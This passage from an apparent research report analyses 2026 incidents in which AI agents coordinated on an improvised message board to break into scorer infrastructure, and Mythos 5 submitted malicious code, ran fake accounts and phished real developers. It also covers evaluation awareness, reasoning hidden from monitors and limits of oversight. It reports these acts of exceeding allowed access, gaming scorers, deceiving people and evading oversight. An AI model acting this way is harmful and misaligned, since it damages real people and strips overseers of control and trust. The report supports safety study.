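| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

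Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. That rate doesn't apply to these models in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were mostly ones that had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat.

### Equals that assigned one another work

Unlike Kimi K2.5's subagents, the agents on the message board had no orchestrator. OpenAI had given each of them its own task, and none was in charge of the others.

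Something like delegation developed anyway when an agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of another agent with the same task, which had started the board, and began dividing up the work. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent.

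But the coordinator could only ask other agents to do things, not order them. It had some act as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its chances were already gone and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent seems to have given in. Other agents, not the coordinator, organised the break-in, and only a quarter of those joining cited an assignment, as the table shows.

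The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared resources and could call for a hold or a veto. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate checked how long the group had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and took over. The owner thanked it when it returned. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But the rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied.

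METR believes the group achieved some things that even a very long-running single agent could not have, because a lone agent can't sacrifice its own task and then learn from the result. METR could not determine how much the coordination helped overall. By July 13, the agents still hadn't found a general way to get past the scorer they imagined.

Anthropic had observed that agents struggle to deal with each other as long-lived peers. These agents managed it unevenly, but on a very large scale. They also shared information freely, and METR noticed no free-riding. By contrast, in the number-sharing experiment by Jha and colleagues, agents rewarded only for their own answers learned to withhold their numbers. The ExploitGym agents were not learning from rewards during the test, so they must have already had the habit of sharing when it began.

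### What the agents inferred about others

Much of the agents' planning depended on what they thought the scorer would know. They called an agent "poisoned" if the flag already appeared in its record, because they expected the scorer to see it there, and they warned newcomers not to look. A false-belief test requires the same kind of inference about what someone else knows or believes. The agents reasoned consistently, but they started from a wrong assumption about who was watching.

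They paid much less attention to people. METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive humans. Only three to six agents were found to have considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One carried on after observing that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part.

In one exception, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent didn't send it. The agent that objected had found the login details that made the break-in possible. So the agents could reason about how an approach would affect a person, but this rarely changed what they did.

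### OpenAI's account of the training

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how this behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained the main model, so almost all the evidence on this question comes from OpenAI. The main model was an internal research model, which about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

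OpenAI trains its leading models to communicate through an official collaboration tool. It reviewed agents' reasoning from past training runs and found that some had improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off. In May, for example, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the shared software store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added to them. OpenAI concluded that training then reinforced the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply.

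The main model had trained during a period when agents were already using a message board, so the July board did not reflect a sudden new ability. OpenAI believes the improvised channels began as a generalisation from the official tool, which would make them a by-product of training for delegation. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not tested it publicly by comparing the model with a similar one trained without the tool. An agent that needs a file and finds a note from another agent might reply without any such training.

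Training also rewarded the agents' inventive use of tools. Some tasks were broken or lacked a tool they needed, and agents that found an unintended way around the problem still earned the reward. In one case, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the interface had no function for this, so the agent gained control of the underlying system and changed the time there. OpenAI found that this kind of probing also increased during one of the training runs.

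The independent evidence also has weaknesses. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model. The team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, which often included large trees of subagents. The Sol agents made errors that the team missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about.

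OpenAI stresses that its test conditions differed from those in its products. In preliminary experiments, its production scaffold and instructions made the models more than 100 times less likely to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. If further experiments confirm this, the scaffold matters about as much for preventing such break-ins as it does for delegation, though it doesn't change what the model has learned.

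On June 27, before the break-in, staff had traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board, but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since shut down the research model and models derived from it, restricted network access, and extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to RL and evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. It also plans to train models to resist messages from unverified channels.

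### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

AISI ran its test 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to stay off it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

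In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. It also sent phishing emails to real developers, according to the news site The Record. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

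Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a secondhand account, describes how the model chose its target. In a run of more than 30 hours, Mythos 5 could not find a way into the simulated network and searched the web for names from the scenario. It found two unrelated developers whose public details happened to match, and concluded that they were part of the exercise. In several of the runs, a setup error had also marked the intended way in as off limits, so these agents, like many of OpenAI's, may have had no permitted way to succeed.

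Coordination contributed much less than it did in the Hugging Face incident. A single agent used the fake accounts to pose as several people. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that separate agents appeared to reuse material that others had left in public, but this takes much less coordination than assigning work.

The model needed tools to search the web, write code and operate accounts over many hours. Reasoning about other people seems to have mattered more here than in the Hugging Face incident, because fake accounts are useful only if they change what the maintainer believes, for instance about how many people want a change. But human attackers use the same trick, and descriptions of it are easy to find. Mythos 5 may have copied it without working out what this maintainer would think, much as a model can pass a false-belief test by following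 the usual plot.

### What Mythos 5 believed about its target

At first, AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real. Chaos Labs reports that Mythos 5 took the developers for part of the exercise. If so, the attack was at least partly due to a mistake about who they were. If the model knew that they were real and unconnected with the test, it went ahead anyway, as many of OpenAI's agents did after recognising that the break-in was outside their task. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI re-examined why the model had pursued the attack and classed what went wrong as failures of alignment.

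In simulations that AISI published in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Running the same scenario on checkpoints from before and after RL would be more informative about which stage of training produced the behaviour. Tests of finished models can't show this, and comparing successive models doesn't identify a cause because they can differ in data, size and training.

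Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) emphasised that Mythos 5 had been running without its cyber safeguards and with deliberate internet access. Anthropic also began an in-depth analysis of what had happened. It separately searched its records because of four other incidents, in which Claude reached real systems after being told it had no internet access. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of a connection and found no further cases as serious. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR. AISI searched about 40,000 of its older transcripts and began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests.

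## What these capabilities add to the risk from more capable systems

Three years before the July incidents, researchers had warned about several of the abilities behind them. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine abilities that could make a model dangerous, including hacking, deception, manipulation, long-range planning and knowing whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. Separate tests are needed to find out whether it would pursue such goals.

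Calling tools and starting subagents are not on the list, but Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a system can make up for a missing ability by getting help from people or other AI systems. Tools and subagents make such help routine, so their risk depends mostly on what they add to a model's other abilities. Theory of mind is closer to the abilities on the list, because deceiving someone requires predicting what they will believe.

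### Tools and the limits on access

A model that only writes text can do little unless a person reads the text and acts on it. With tools, its text can directly trigger actions such as sending an email, changing a file or starting a program. Potential harm therefore grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its work, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) observes, even if the model's weights stay the same.

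Tools also let people improve a model after its developer has finished testing it. Toolformer's brief fine-tuning made GPT-J better at arithmetic than GPT-3. In the NVIDIA experiment that Lambert cites, the same model repaired about nine times as many software faults in one scaffold as in another, so a tester who had only the worse scaffold would have badly underestimated the model. According to the trade association techUK, AISI's first report on trends in advanced AI, published in December 2025, found that scaffolds remain a key factor in what the best systems can do. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training computation will miss these gains. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model when someone builds a better scaffold for it.

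The best reply is that tools let the operator intervene. The scaffold runs every call, so it can block a call, require a person's approval or keep a record. The operator can also remove a tool immediately without retraining the model, so an ability that depends on a tool is easier to control than the same ability in the weights.

This is a good argument as long as the operator knows what the agent can reach. In July, OpenAI's agents used a shared software store as a message board. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. Strict limits also make an agent less useful, so there is constant pressure to relax them.

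Better models may need some tools less, as the weak gains on mathematics in *TIDE-Bench* suggest. But they still need tools to send emails or log in to servers, and those tools matter most for risk.

### Delegation and the work of reviewing it

A single instruction to Kimi K2.6 can start up to 300 subagents. If a reviewer needs five minutes to skim each subagent's record, checking all 300 takes 25 hours. The orchestrator's record contains the plan and the subagents' short reports, but not what they did to produce them. Each subagent's record may contain only one small job, with no sign of its purpose.

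People can exploit this deliberately. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't. The capable model received only parts that looked harmless, and the combination succeeded more often than either model alone. A filter that checks each request separately can't reliably detect this kind of misuse.

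When Anthropic searched for incidents like the four above, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which would take a person about 77 years of full-time work to read at one minute each. Claude read them instead, so Anthropic was relying on a model to check the conduct of closely related models.

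A sceptic could reply that delegation adds little to what a single agent could do with the same computation. Lyu and colleagues' results support this, since a single agent built programs as well or better at equal cost. On this view, the danger comes from the amount of computation, which an operator can cap without banning subagents. Delegation may even help with oversight, because the orchestrator must write its instructions in ordinary language and the scaffold can give each subagent only the tools it needs.

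The point about computation is convincing for how hard a task an agent can do, but not for how fast the agent can do it. On one of Moonshot's tests, K2.5 worked up to 4.5 times as fast with subagents as without. At that rate, nine hours of work takes two, which leaves staff much less time to notice a problem and stop it.

The written instructions are useful to a reviewer only if the important decisions appear in the text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. One of these properties is the need to reason in writing. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for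 earlier models was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

### Persuasion without theory of mind

The third capability seems to have the most obvious link to harm, since con artists and propagandists manipulate what other people believe. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Lies, damned lies, and language statistics*, review the evidence on deception and persuasion by language models. They consider risks from fraud and political misinformation to addictive AI companions and misaligned autonomous systems, and conclude that models are already about as persuasive as untrained people. Their 2024 preprint, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, called the effects relatively small but said that fine-tuning, images and sound, or social factors could increase them.

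Untrained people are a weak comparison, but in some experiments models were also more persuasive than people with a reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a persuader argued for a particular answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded them more often than humans who were paid for succeeding, whether the answer it argued for was right or wrong.

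In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. The model was about as good at strengthening belief in a theory as at weakening it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. The researchers told the model to persuade in both experiments, so the results show what models can do on request but give little evidence of how often a model would try to manipulate someone unasked.

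They also don't show that models persuade by using theory of mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a game in which a persuader reveals facts selectively to get someone to choose one of three policies. The right facts depend on what the listener already knows and cares about. When the listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, models did very well if the researchers told them its knowledge and preferences, but worse than chance if they had to ask or infer. People did moderately well in both cases. With human listeners, though, the models beat human persuaders even when they had to find out the listener's knowledge and preferences for themselves. The models evidently persuaded in other ways, such as through rhetoric.

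This weakens the argument that better theory of mind will make models much more persuasive. It also means a model that scores poorly on false-belief tests could still be persuasive. Theory of mind probably matters more for keeping up a deception, since the deceiver has to remember what each person has seen and been told.

Cooperating with others and explaining things well both require information about what they know and believe. A tutor has to work out which mistaken idea led to a pupil's wrong answer, and an agent handing over a job has to know what its colleague hasn't seen. In *SimpleToM*, models often knew that Mary was unaware of the mould in the chips but failed to use this when predicting what she would do. Closing that gap would make models better at warning her and at selling her the chips. Developers can't easily keep one of these abilities and remove the other, so training and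 limits on use seem more promising than trying to remove the inference itself.

### Models that suspect a test

A model can also reason about what its evaluators know and intend. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

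Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share q of test runs. It misbehaves at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the others. The evaluators then observe

q · a + (1 − q) · b.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, and the evaluators see misbehaviour in 1% of all runs. If the suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves 1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test. But if it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, it must misbehave in 25% of the runs where it doesn't. The 1% average is consistent with both cases. In the second case, the rate in real use depends on how often the model suspects a test there, which may be much less often.

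The 96% figure doesn't show which case applies, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring the effect. Reviewers looked for internal signs that Claude was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts had such signs, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the choices.

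Researchers can alter a model's internal signals to check whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 2025, Anthropic weakened the signals linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Evaluators can also vary what they tell the model. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

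Concern about this predates the July incidents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened their results.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is, because it may do things there that it would not do to real people. This was a possible excuse for Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found the excuse weak. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar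 results in models from other developers, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as simulated.

So when a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, though bad behaviour still counts as evidence. A high rate of suspicion isn't bad in itself, because the models were being tested, and noticing this may only require recognising an artificial scenario. Anthropic's principles for Claude allow it to say that it suspects a test, provided that it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Training a model not to mention tests would remove a useful warning without necessarily changing what it infers. More realistic tests seem the better remedy, though they are harder to build, and become harder still as models learn what tests look like.

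### Forecasts from loss and from fine-tuning

Developers would have more time to prepare if they could predict a dangerous ability before a model has it. Pretraining loss falls fairly predictably with computation, roughly as

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation and E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. Researchers estimate E, A and α from small training runs. To take invented numbers, suppose that E is 1.7 and that each tenfold increase in computation reduces the rest of the loss by 30%. A small run that reaches 2.7 implies 2.4 with ten times the computation and 2.19 with a hundred times. Du and colleagues found that several abilities appeared at a loss of about 2.2, so a developer could expect these abilities near the end of the largest run.

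This works only if someone already knows the loss threshold at which the ability appears, and Du and colleagues found theirs by training models that passed it. The threshold also depends on the text used to measure the loss and on how the developer divides that text into tokens, so it doesn't carry over directly to another company's model. If no model has yet shown an ability, developers can use the loss curve to predict when a model will reach a given loss, but not when it will gain the ability.

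Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump in performance appear in weaker models, and that with more fine-tuning data it appears in weaker models still. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models rise above chance at a loss of 2.50 after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, at 2.45 after 1,600 and at 2.40 after 400. If each further fourfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by another 0.05, a model with only about six examples in its prompt would need a loss of about 2.25. Researchers can make this forecast before any model reaches that loss.

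Snell and colleagues fitted a more elaborate curve and tested it on four benchmarks where the answer was already known, including MMLU and school mathematics. In some cases they could use smaller models to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would do better than chance. This gives useful but limited warning, because a new generation of models may use far more than four times the computation of the last.

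*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a few underlying factors explain most differences in benchmark scores among about 100 public models. It also showed that simpler tests could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of RL training and correctly predicted the later performance of a 100,000-GPU-hour run.

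### What the forecasts would have missed

Pretraining loss would not have revealed the gains from the scaffold in *Recursive Language Models*. The scaffold raised GPT-5's score on the questions about pairs of users from almost zero to more than half, but the weights, and so the loss, stayed the same. Ruan and colleagues' method could do better, but only after someone had built the scaffold and tested several models in it.

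With RL, the starting model's loss is again a poor guide, because two developers can train the same base model for very different behaviour. In ReTool, supervised fine-tuning would have given a better hint, since it produced about a third of the total gain on the 2024 AIME before RL began. Once RL was under way, Khatri and colleagues' curves might have predicted more of the rise, but they only predict scores on the kind of problem the model is practising, not capabilities that arise as by-products of training.

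Abilities that arise as by-products of training are the hardest to forecast. To forecast an ability by fine-tuning, researchers must first name it and collect examples of it. Probably nobody at OpenAI had prepared examples of isolated agents setting up a message board, and no existing benchmark would have predicted it.

Forecasts therefore can't replace testing at several points. Shevlane and colleagues recommended studying weaker models before a large training run, and testing again during training and before release. The cases of RL and scaffolds suggest also testing whenever developers change the tools or the scaffold, using the best scaffold the testers can build. Testing one checkpoint isn't enough, because ability doesn't always rise steadily. Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agent got worse for about 40 training steps before it recovered. Testing also has to start before a company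 uses a model internally. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on an internal research model, so a test just before public release would have come too late.

Even a well-timed test may not show the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

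### METR's review and the argument from limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment because they probably lacked strong covert abilities (abilities to do harm without detection), severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It lists limitations to this argument, including that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

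In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities, and much less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

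A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if it has bad goals and nobody is watching. Once a model gains that ability, even without becoming less aligned, the case for safety has to rest on its goals or on the safeguards, where Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence much weaker.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. In November, METR published a longer review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used much more non-public data and dealt with the risk that models speed up AI research itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought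 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold is set low enough to leave time for a response, which helps only if the developer can tell when a model crosses it.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone can yet judge these risks well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She says OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their RL training after the incidents to improve safety.

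For now, limited ability is easier to check than good intentions, so it makes sense for developers to rely on it where they can. But METR's agreement applied to particular models with particular tools. A developer that wants to make the same argument again has to test each new model, and retest old ones when someone gives them a better scaffold.
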